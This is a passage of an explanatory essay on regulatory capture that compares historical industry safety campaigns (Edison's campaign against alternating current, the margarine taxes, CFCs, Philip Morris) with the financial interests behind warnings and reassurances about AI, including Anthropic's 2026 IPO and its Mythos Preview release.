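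The Act also let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission approved. The commission had to find that the laboratory would protect children at least as well as an outside one, and that the manufacturer could not pressure the laboratory's staff. In 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories, a few months after the company agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty over the lead paint.

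Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law, could comply with it more easily than small businesses that had recalled nothing. Its sales were large enough to pay for its own laboratories. Someone who made wooden toys in a garage had to pay an outside laboratory and could spread the bill over perhaps a few hundred toys. Small makers protested that the law would put them out of business, and the commission postponed much of the testing. In 2011 Congress relaxed some of the requirements for makers with no more than $1 million in annual sales, though it kept outside testing for lead paint.

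This looks like a clear case of capture, but the facts also fit a more innocent explanation, in which Congress was reacting to a real danger, did not think carefully about small workshops, and corrected part of the mistake three years later. To choose between the two explanations, one would need to know who asked for the exception for company laboratories and whether those laboratories were any less reliable.

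### What would prove capture?

Stigler would have been less cautious. He wrote that the true purpose of a law should be deduced from its effects, so whoever gained from it was probably meant to gain. But every regulation makes somebody better off, so the existence of winners doesn't show that the law was meant to benefit them.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. They compare a company with a motive to a son who had a bitter argument with his father days before someone murdered the father. Detectives should certainly talk to the son, but the argument alone wouldn't convict him. By their standard, anyone who claims that an industry has captured a rule should show three things:

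1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. That the industry deliberately worked for this change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The GDPR does not meet this standard as a case of entry-barrier capture, because the large companies did not seek the barrier. Mattel's request for the commission's approval is some evidence of action, but the request relied on an exception already in the law, and the harm to the public is unproven. The scrubber rule comes closer, since low-sulphur coal offered a cheaper way to cut pollution and the eastern coal interests were happy to see it lose its advantage. But that doesn't prove they caused the rule, and a full case would need a record of what they did.

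Researchers have checked some past accusations of capture and found them unsupported. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the airwaves to broadcasting, and scholars later treated this as a classic case of established stations keeping out competitors. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* reports that David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the evidence and found no sign that the stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected reception on the sets people already owned.

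The standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may miss some real cases, since companies don't always leave a record of their lobbying. They think false accusations are more common than missed cases. A failure to prove capture therefore doesn't clear a company, though it should make critics less confident.

Even proven capture is not always a reason to repeal a rule. Suppose a safety rule would bring benefits worth $100 million at a cost of $40 million, and lobbying reduces the net benefit by $30 million. The public still gains $30 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If lobbying reduced the net benefit by $70 million, the public would be $10 million worse off than with no rule. They call this strong capture and suspect that it is rare.

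Stigler was describing entry-barrier capture. Carpenter and Moss think weakening capture is probably more common today, partly because it is easier to organize. Nearly every company in an industry can agree on wanting lower costs, but a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others, so they are more likely to fight over it. Repealing the rule would make little sense as a remedy for weakening capture, because it would give the industry what it wanted.

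Companies sometimes support restrictions on their own business, as DuPont did with CFCs and Philip Morris with tobacco. A company may do this to burden its competitors, but it may also think the rule is right, or already meet the standard and have little to lose. It may prefer one national rule to fifty different state laws, fear a harsher rule, or hope customers will trust a regulated product more. Several of these motives are selfish, but only some lead to a worse rule for the public.

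Companies may publicly support regulation for very different reasons, so the specific provisions they lobby for are better evidence of their motives. If a company opposes a version of a rule that would be equally safe but cost small rivals less, the suspicion that it wants to keep competitors out becomes much stronger. That suspicion weakens if the company asks lawmakers to exempt small rivals, but it may still be trying to make the rule easier on itself. Researchers can check for this by comparing successive drafts of the law to see which duties were removed, then finding out who asked for their removal.

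## When has alarm served established firms, and was the danger real?

Historians can usually say more about the motives behind an old alarm than anyone can about a current one, because company records often become public only after a dispute is over. Thomas Edison's electricity company, American dairy farmers and American newspapers each spread alarm about a rival's product. The chemical company DuPont and the cigarette maker Philip Morris resemble the AI companies more, because they came to support government limits on a product of their own.

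### Alternating current

Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. It supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at 110 volts. That voltage was too low to serve customers more than about a mile away. In 1886 George Westinghouse began selling a system based on alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise or lower the voltage of alternating current, so Westinghouse could send it long distances at high voltage and reduce the voltage before it entered a building.

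Sending power at high voltage saved a great deal of money. The power a wire carries is the voltage times the current, but the power it wastes as heat rises with the square of the current. Sending the same power at 1,000 volts instead of 110 takes about a ninth of the current, so the same wire wastes only about an eightieth as much. At 110 volts, Edison had to use thick copper wires, which became more expensive in 1887 when a French syndicate bought up much of the world's copper and drove up the price. By the end of that year Westinghouse had 68 power stations to Edison's 121, although he had started four years later.

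Early in 1888 Edison's company sent newspapers and electricity companies a pamphlet, "A Warning", in which it accused its competitors of infringing its patents and described accidental deaths from alternating current. In June the electrical engineer Harold Brown also argued against alternating current in a letter to the *New York Post*, then asked the city's Board of Electrical Control to limit it to 300 volts. A system designed for 1,000 volts would have needed about eleven times as much copper to work as efficiently at 300, so the limit would have removed most of Westinghouse's advantage.

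Brown denied that he was working for Edison, but he used Edison's laboratory and one of Edison's assistants. At Columbia College on 30 July, he gave a dog shocks of up to 1,000 volts of direct current and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Critics objected that the earlier shocks had weakened the dog, so four days later he killed three more with alternating current alone.

New York State had decided that year to execute criminals by electricity instead of hanging. Brown won the contract to supply the equipment, and Edison's company gave him $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators through another manufacturer, Thomson-Houston. Newspapers could then report that the state killed murderers with the same current Westinghouse wanted to bring into people's homes. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* exposed the arrangement by publishing letters stolen from Brown's office. A year later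 the state took two attempts to execute William Kemmler with a Westinghouse generator.

Hughes (1958), in *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*, called the affair a macabre chapter in the history of marketing. The stolen letters show a company paying for a campaign that would hurt its competitor, which is the kind of evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for. But high-voltage wires really were killing people, at least five of them in New York in the last four months of 1889. One was John Feeks, a telegraph lineman who touched a wire that was in contact with a lighting cable several streets away. His body hung burning above a crowded Manhattan street for most of an hour.

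The historians who publish Edison's papers at Rutgers University conclude that some of his motives were plainly self-serving. They also think he sincerely believed that alternating current did more damage to living cells than direct current, and that high voltages did not belong in public streets. In a private letter of November 1886, more than a year before the campaign, he had written, "Just as certain as death Westinghouse will kill a customer within six months". Later research partly supported him. Alternating current at household frequencies can stop the heart from pumping at a fraction of the strength that direct current would need.

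But Brown did exaggerate. He blamed Westinghouse's systems for 30 deaths, but a trade magazine that investigated could attribute at most two to them.

Edison's proposed remedy is better evidence of self-interest than his warning is. Chicago and most European cities made companies bury their high-voltage lines, and Edison had buried his own low-voltage ones. But in November 1889 he argued that burying Westinghouse's lines would only move the deaths underground, and that the only safe solution was to limit the voltage. Burying the lines would have cost Westinghouse money, but a low limit would have removed the main reason to buy his system.

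The campaign frightened many people but did not save Edison's system. New York began cutting down overhead wires that winter but did not ban the current they carried. Bills to limit the voltage nearly passed in Ohio and Virginia. Edison's company began developing alternating-current equipment in 1890, and two years later it merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric. A historian quoted in GE's *Ghost in the Machine* gives the switch to alternating current as one reason for the merger.

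### Margarine

American dairy farmers gained much more from their campaign against margarine. This cheap French substitute for butter reached the United States in the 1870s, and within a decade 37 American companies were making it, according to National Geographic. The podcast 99% Invisible reports that supporters of the dairy industry spread false stories about its ingredients and how it was made. Inverse's *America's Forgotten War on Margarine* reports that some people claimed it caused cancer or insanity. During the debate in Congress, David Henderson of Iowa compared it to the witches' brew in *Macbeth*, according to Encyclopedia Dubuque.

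Dairy farmers also reasonably complained that dealers dyed margarine yellow and passed it off as butter. Supporters of a federal law asked how it could ruin an honest business to sell its product under its own name.

New York banned margarine in 1884, but the state's highest court struck down the ban as an attempt to protect the dairy industry from fair competition, Sentient Media reports. Congress taxed margarine instead. From 1886 it charged 2 cents a pound and made manufacturers, wholesalers and shopkeepers buy annual licences. In 1902 it raised the tax on yellow margarine to 10 cents. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record (1901), cut the tax to a quarter of a cent for margarine that was not coloured to look like butter. According to the Senate Committee on Agriculture and Forestry's *Oleomargarine and Other Imitation Dairy Products, Etc* (1901), one purpose was to encourage people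 to buy "the genuine article".

A tax on yellow dye makes some sense as a measure against fraud, because the colour fooled people. But butter is often pale, especially in winter, and butter makers could dye it yellow without paying the tax. Labelling rules would also have done less harm to customers who knowingly chose margarine. In Minneapolis and St Paul in 1916, good margarine cost 26 cents a pound on average and good butter 40 cents, according to MNopedia. If manufacturers had passed on all of the higher tax, yellow margarine would have cost about 36 cents, and customers would have lost about 70 per cent of their saving over butter. Many families bought white margarine and mixed in the colouring at home.

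The two sides were still arguing about nutrition when Congress considered repeal in 1948. The Senate Finance Committee's *Issues of Oleomargarine Tax Repeal* (1948) sets out the claims of both. Opponents of the tax cited the American Medical Association and the New York Academy of Medicine, which both considered margarine with added vitamins as nutritious as butter. They also cited a Chicago study that compared children whose only table fat was margarine with children who ate butter, and found that the margarine group grew normally.

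The dairy side replied that butter contained an unidentified "growth-promoting factor" that babies needed. Hugo Sommer, a professor of dairy industry in Wisconsin, objected that the Chicago study had followed children for six months to two years but hadn't reported how many stayed for the full period. His criticism was fair, but even a short study is better evidence than a claim about a substance nobody has identified.

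Margarine did later prove harmful, but for reasons the campaigners of 1886 had never suggested. Manufacturers in the twentieth century hardened vegetable oils by a process that creates trans fats, which research from the 1990s onwards linked to heart disease. The campaigners were wrong about the margarine of their day, and they could not have foreseen the later problem because that margarine was mostly beef fat.

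*If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (Dupré, 1999) analyses these laws as a contest between interest groups and finds that Canada's were even stricter. The farmers won, although the simplest version of Stigler's theory would predict a win for the manufacturers, since a few dozen firms should have found it easier to organize than millions of farmers. But farmers had votes in many congressional districts, and each could see that cheap margarine threatened the price of milk.

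Farmers began to disagree about the margarine taxes once margarine manufacturers were buying large amounts of soybean and cottonseed oil. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax Reform with a Side of Margarine* explains that Midwestern politicians then had to please soybean growers as well as dairy farmers. The Depression and wartime rationing had also accustomed more families to margarine. Congress repealed the taxes in 1950, 64 years after first imposing them. During the debate, Cecil White of California told the House that both sides admitted it was "definitely an economic fight".

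### The War of the Worlds

American newspaper publishers in the 1930s had reason to dislike radio, which was taking their advertisers during the Depression and could report news before they printed it. In December 1933 they pressed the networks into an agreement to air only two five-minute news bulletins a day, but the agreement soon broke down.

On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, in which realistic news flashes described Martians landing in New Jersey. The next morning the *New York Times* ran the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact". Other papers reported people fleeing their homes and being treated for shock.

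The psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic support in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He used a poll taken about six weeks after the broadcast to help estimate that 6 million people had heard it. About 28 per cent of listeners had believed it was news, and about 70 per cent of those had been frightened or disturbed:

6 million × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1.2 million

The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow disputed this in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013). C. E. Hooper, a ratings company, had telephoned 5,000 households that night and asked what they were listening to. Only 2 per cent named Welles's programme or anything similar. Far more people were listening to a popular ventriloquist on another network. Pooley and Socolow also pointed out that people can be frightened without panicking. Cantril's detailed interviews could not establish how many people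 had panicked, because his team chose more than 100 of its 135 interviewees for having been upset.

The Hooper survey is probably the better guide to the size of the audience, because it asked people what they were doing at the time. By the time of Cantril's poll, the broadcast had been widely reported, and some people may have wrongly believed they had heard it. But Hooper's callers missed homes without telephones and anyone who tuned in after the call. About 27 million American homes had a radio. If 2 per cent of them were tuned to Welles, with two or three people listening in each, the audience was about 1.3 million. Cantril's percentages would then give roughly 250,000 frightened people, which is still a large number but only about a fifth of his figure.

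Pooley and Socolow argue that newspapers exaggerated the panic to discredit radio as a source of news. The trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* did use the panic to question whether radio was "competent to perform the news job". But the *New York Times* alone reported receiving 875 telephone calls about the broadcast, so its reporters had some reason to think something serious was happening, and only a few hours on a Sunday night to check. Publishers also owned or had ties to more than a quarter of American radio stations, so many had a stake in both businesses. Hasty, poor reporting explains the headlines about as well as a wish to discredit radio does, and nobody has found letters like Brown's that would show the motive.

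The newspapers got a good story but little else. The Federal Communications Commission investigated the broadcast but did not punish CBS. Radio news kept growing, and within three years Americans were relying on it to follow the war.

### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were in most refrigerators and spray cans by the early 1970s. They do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained in *Nature* why this last quality might be dangerous. The gases would last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom could then destroy ozone, which shields the earth from much of that light, in two steps:

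Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the process thousands of times.

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It replied that nobody had confirmed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, which was true in 1974, and promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1980 DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group that opposed further American rules. DuPont soon cut back its search for substitutes.

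British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986, before anyone had proved what caused the hole, DuPont and the Alliance said they would accept an international limit on CFCs. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted going further. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel organized by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. DuPont announced on 24 March that it would stop making CFCs.

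James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe offered a commercial explanation in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). CFCs earned DuPont about $600 million a year, only about 2 per cent of its sales, and the basic patents had expired long before. The substitutes would cost several times as much and be much harder for a small chemical company to develop. An international treaty would also stop European producers from supplying customers whom American rules had forced DuPont to give up. A ban could therefore replace an ordinary product with a profitable one, much as the model of raising rivals' costs predicts.

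This is a better explanation of why DuPont could afford to change its mind than of when it did. Its patents, costs and competitors were the same on 24 March as on 4 March, but the new evidence had come out in between. That evidence also made a stricter treaty much more likely, so DuPont may have been responding to the likely treaty as well as the science. By moving first, it could take credit for a change that governments were about to require.

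DuPont had no finished substitute waiting in 1987. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), found that the prospect of regulation drove companies to develop alternatives, rather than the alternatives leading to regulation. DuPont's commercial interest is easier to see in what it asked for afterwards. Some of its replacements, HCFCs, also damaged ozone, though much less than CFCs, and the industry lobbied to keep selling them for decades.

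It's unclear how much DuPont gained overall. It became a leading supplier of the new refrigerants, but had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research and factories. Many customers also found ways to manage without its chemicals. Electronics companies, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make boards that did not need cleaning. The danger is no longer in serious doubt. Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

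### Philip Morris

Philip Morris and the other cigarette companies spent decades disputing the evidence against smoking. In 1999, Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical consensus that cigarettes cause lung cancer. The next year, the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over tobacco. Philip Morris then began to support a law giving the FDA that authority, and negotiated over it with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Congress passed the law in June 2009.

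Two of Philip Morris's main competitors, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard, fought the bill. Opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's best-known brand. Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, and its rivals argued that new limits on advertising would make it harder to win smokers away from Marlboro. The law also required the FDA's permission for any new tobacco product that was not "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale in February 2007. This would burden a company that was happy with its existing brands much less than one that needed a new product to catch up.

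These are good reasons to expect the law to help the market leader. But the rivals had their own reason to complain, because they would have preferred no regulation at all. The law also charged each company for the FDA's work according to its market share, so Philip Morris paid roughly half of the cigarette makers' bill. Another provision protected the whole industry by forbidding the agency to ban cigarettes outright or to require that their nicotine be reduced to zero.

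*Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), by Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, draws on the company's internal documents. McDaniel and Malone found that the company worried its bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. It hoped regulation would make it look responsible and help it in lawsuits. These motives were selfish, but they had little to do with shutting out competitors, which its rivals alleged was the purpose.

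Philip Morris still had nearly half the market ten years after the law passed. That could be because the law had locked in its lead, or because smokers tend to stay with a brand. The law did not protect the company from e-cigarettes, which the FDA brought under its main tobacco rules only in 2016. The start-up Juul grew so fast that in 2018 Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, paid $12.8 billion for a 35 per cent stake in it, and later lost almost all of the money.

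Like Yandle's Baptists, public health groups supported the law for their own reasons. Whatever Philip Morris wanted from the law, the company was acknowledging a danger that doctors had established decades earlier.

### Profit and truth

| Case | Was the danger real? | Did the firm or industry gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating current | Yes, though Brown exaggerated it | No, Edison's system lost |
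| Margarine | The fraud was real, but the health claims were mostly false | Yes, for decades |
| *The War of the Worlds* | Mostly not, since few people panicked | Little beyond a good story |
| CFCs | Yes | Possibly |
| Cigarettes | Yes | Possibly, but the law did not stop e-cigarettes |

In these five cases, how much firms gained from a warning was a poor guide to whether it was true. The dairy industry gained the most, and its health claims were mostly false. Edison's side gained almost nothing by warning of a danger that was killing people in the street. Someone who dismissed Edison's warnings in 1889 because he sold a competing system would have been right that he had a commercial interest, but the wires were still dangerous.

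Five famous cases cannot show how often warnings that profit established firms are true. They may also overstate how often companies scheme, because a campaign is more likely to become famous if stolen letters expose it.

None of these companies gave the first warning about its own product. Edison, the dairy farmers and the newspapers attacked other people's products. DuPont agreed to give up CFCs 14 years after two academics had warned about them. Philip Morris accepted the medical consensus 49 years after the major studies of 1950, when denying it had become more embarrassing than admitting it. Neither DuPont nor Philip Morris warned about a danger from its own future products before outsiders could check, so their history cannot show whether an AI company that does so is being honest or playing a trick. A company that sells only closed models and warns about open-source ones is more like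 Edison.

The biologists who called for a pause before the Asilomar conference were the first to warn about their own technique, but they were academics without a product to sell. The nearest thing to a counterexample in business is Thomson-Houston, which competed with Westinghouse to sell alternating-current equipment. Its chief inventor, Elihu Thomson, had been designing safety devices for the system since 1885. The historian W. Bernard Carlson found in Thomson's letters that Thomson repeatedly pressed his company to take the danger more seriously. Customers were leaving out the safety devices and using badly insulated wire to save money. In February 1889 Thomson wrote to Charles Coffin, who ran the business, that "it would be better not to have the business than incur the risks".

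That October, after an accident at a New York company that used Thomson-Houston equipment, Coffin asked Thomson to write a reassuring article called "How to Make Electricity Safe". Thomson refused because the customer had installed the equipment badly and he would not defend the work. When Coffin pressed him, Thomson said he felt like resigning. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he had no solution to all the problems of high-voltage current in large cities.

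Thomson's fear seems to have been sincere, but he also had a commercial motive. In March 1888 he had suggested advertising how much safer his company's installations were than Westinghouse's. The publicity would force Westinghouse to fit safety devices, and since Thomson-Houston held the patents on the best ones, he hoped this would stop Westinghouse from taking more of the market.

He is still not quite a counterexample. He gave his bluntest warnings in private letters, when New York's newspapers were already reporting many deaths from electric wires. His company took no public position on whether alternating current was safe, and kept selling it.

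## Who gains from alarm about AI, and who gains from reassurance?

Historians know what Edison's company paid for because somebody stole Brown's letters. The money behind the argument over AI is easier to trace, because an American company must publish detailed financial information before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its account on 26 October 2026. Less than four weeks later, it raised $81.3 billion in a record initial public offering (IPO), according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

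### Frontier developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

Anthropic's founders have a great deal at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the prospectus, reports that Dario Amodei held about 240.6 million shares and was selling 3.4 million of them. At the offer price of $83, the sale brought him about $280 million, and the shares he kept were worth about $19.7 billion. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that all seven founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropic causes. Fulfilling that pledge would leave him about $4 billion. He profits when the share price rises, and alarm about AI can push it either way.

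Warnings advertise how powerful the product is, attract researchers who want to work on safety, and help executives get a hearing when lawmakers draft rules. But they also frighten those lawmakers. Anthropic told investors that an accident with any company's frontier model could set off a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. A chief executive's years of warnings about a danger make it easier to argue that the company knew of it.

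Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also sets out who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of other people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they like. These arrangements allow Anthropic's managers to turn down profits for the sake of safety, but don't require them to.

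Google and Amazon each own more than 5 per cent of Anthropic. Google also sells a rival model, and Amazon rents computers to Anthropic, which has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Neither Google nor Amazon would gain much from alarm that shrank the whole industry.

### Open models, chips and venture capital

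Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising. It has given away many of its models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Good free models help Meta because they keep it from depending on a competitor's. In August 2026 it released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Mark Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models, as Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*.

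A company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or monitor how they use it. A rule requiring either would hurt Meta's open models far more than Anthropic's closed ones, so developers of open models usually gain from reassurance. But they gain from one kind of alarm, the fear that a few closed companies will control AI.

Chip makers sell to almost everyone in the industry. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 106 per cent higher than a year earlier, and it disclosed $99 billion in equity investments, The Information reported. A slowdown in building data centres would hurt both its sales and its investments. Alarm can also lead to export controls. In May 2026 Anthropic called for tighter American restrictions on chips for China, according to a brief published with The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*.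 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has often criticized predictions of doom, which fits his company's interests. But chip makers also invest in the companies whose leaders give the warnings. In July AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside a deal to supply chips, The Information reported.

Venture investors' interests depend on what they own. Andreessen's firm has backed many start-ups, including Mistral, a French company that releases open models, and it would lose money if safety rules were too expensive for those companies. Lightspeed Venture Partners has also invested in Mistral, but it joined Anthropic's 2025 funding round as well, according to Zakomoldina of the investment site Oninvest. A rule that burdened open models and spared Anthropic would raise the value of Lightspeed's stake in Anthropic and lower the value of its stake in Mistral.

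### Safety organisations and the people who fund them

Most AI safety organisations depend on donations. If donors decided AI was safe, many of these organisations would have to close, so Andreessen's remark about people "paid to be doomers" has some basis. But the sums are small by the industry's standards. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders, committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Anthropic took in more than that every day in the third quarter of 2026.

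Two of the main funders have also owned part of Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part in the same round, according to a page on the EA Forum. An American prospectus has to name directors, senior executives and anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of the shares, but smaller investors often don't have to be named.

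Tallinn's exact stake is not public, according to Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*. In Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), he said later funding rounds had considerably diluted it. Forbes estimated that he invested about $60 million in all and now owns 1.15 per cent of the company. At the offer price, that stake would be worth $15.6 billion, or 260 times what he paid, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. He can't sell any of it for several months.

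His fear of AI predates this investment, so he did not adopt it to promote the company. According to CzechCrunch, he came to believe around 2008 that advanced AI could endanger humanity, and by 2014, seven years before he invested in Anthropic, he had co-founded two organisations to study such risks. He has admitted that funding a careful AI company also helps to spread the technology he fears.

One of those organisations, the Future of Life Institute, published the March 2023 call, signed by Musk, for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. A lasting pause would have made shares in any AI company less valuable, and Tallinn stood to lose a lot of money if it became permanent. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic, whose model was weaker than GPT-4, could have used the six months to catch up. Nobody has shown that this was Tallinn's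 reason for supporting the pause.

Less is known about Moskovitz's stake. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Neither the number of shares nor their present value is public. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that the couple have given away more than $4 billion. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, a higher price would give it more to donate without making the couple richer.

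Most of the money given away by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that it will become one of the two main channels for donations from people who get rich when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic's employees have promised to give away billions, and safety groups are among the likely recipients, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had joined Anthropic by early 2025 (Fortune (2025)).

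These holdings give the funders little reason to exaggerate the danger of AI in general, since strict rules or a long pause would make the shares worth less. But they do give safety organisations a reason to criticise Anthropic less than its competitors. Any influence from the money would therefore most likely show in what these organisations leave unsaid about Anthropic.

### Academics and journalists

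Academics compete for grants, jobs and readers, and alarm can help with all of them. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute devoted to the dangers of AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* the same year. Both pairs had a book to sell, so readers can't tell from the profit motive which was right. Scholars who study discrimination or surveillance also have a stake in the debate, because they may get less money and attention if it centers on extinction.

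Frightening stories attract readers to newspapers, as the morning after the radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds* showed. But some publishers license their articles to AI companies, and others are suing those companies for using articles without permission. Donors also pay for some of the reporting on AI. The publication Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy.

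### Was Mythos an advertisement?

The first motive on Alexander's list was advertising. The clearest test case began in early April 2026, when Anthropic published a detailed account of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it could be dangerous in the wrong hands. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in Andrew Ng's education company's newsletter, *The Batch*, described the move as unusual.

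Anthropic gave a group of partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems first. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. Anthropic said it wanted to release models of this strength to everyone eventually, but first needed better safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous output.

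Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then charging $100 million for a shelter (Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). He competes with Anthropic for the same customers, so his motives deserve as much scrutiny as Amodei's. Other critics suspected that Anthropic delayed the release because the model cost too much to run for millions of users, and pointed out how much open-source models could already do (AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback*). Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found the security risk credible and thought the delay was reasonable.

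The cost explanation has some support. Going by the prices in *Behold Mythos!*, Mythos Preview cost about four times as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. But high running costs and a real danger could both have been reasons to limit access, and either would have made the restricted release sensible even if it brought no publicity.

Neowin objected that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the company's claims. Outsiders could not verify the total, which Anthropic put at thousands of serious flaws, but they can check individual flaws. For example, Anthropic said one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. OpenBSD's maintainers can tell whether such a flaw exists, regardless of what Anthropic hoped to gain by announcing it.

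If fear sells, investors or customers should have responded to it. Anthropic's value at successive funding rounds gives some idea of what investors thought:

| Date | Valuation | Average growth per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 20% |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 16% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 36% |
| November 2026 (IPO price) | about $1.5 trillion | 8% |

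Anthropic's valuation rose fastest in the months when it announced Mythos Preview, as the advertising theory predicts, but investors may just have been paying for sales, which were growing equally fast. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, about two and a half times as much. The valuation grew by about the same factor between February and May.

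Most customers could not buy Mythos Preview, so they were paying for other models. News about it may still have brought some of them to Anthropic, but no published figures separate this effect from ordinary demand. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead mainly to its early focus on business customers. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when news about dangerous AI was widespread. Mowshowitz blames several unpopular models and stronger competition. Customers seem to have cared more about how well the models worked than about how frightening they were.

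The share sale is even harder to interpret. Anthropic warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The shares still closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The warning didn't scare investors away, but they may have bought the shares despite it.

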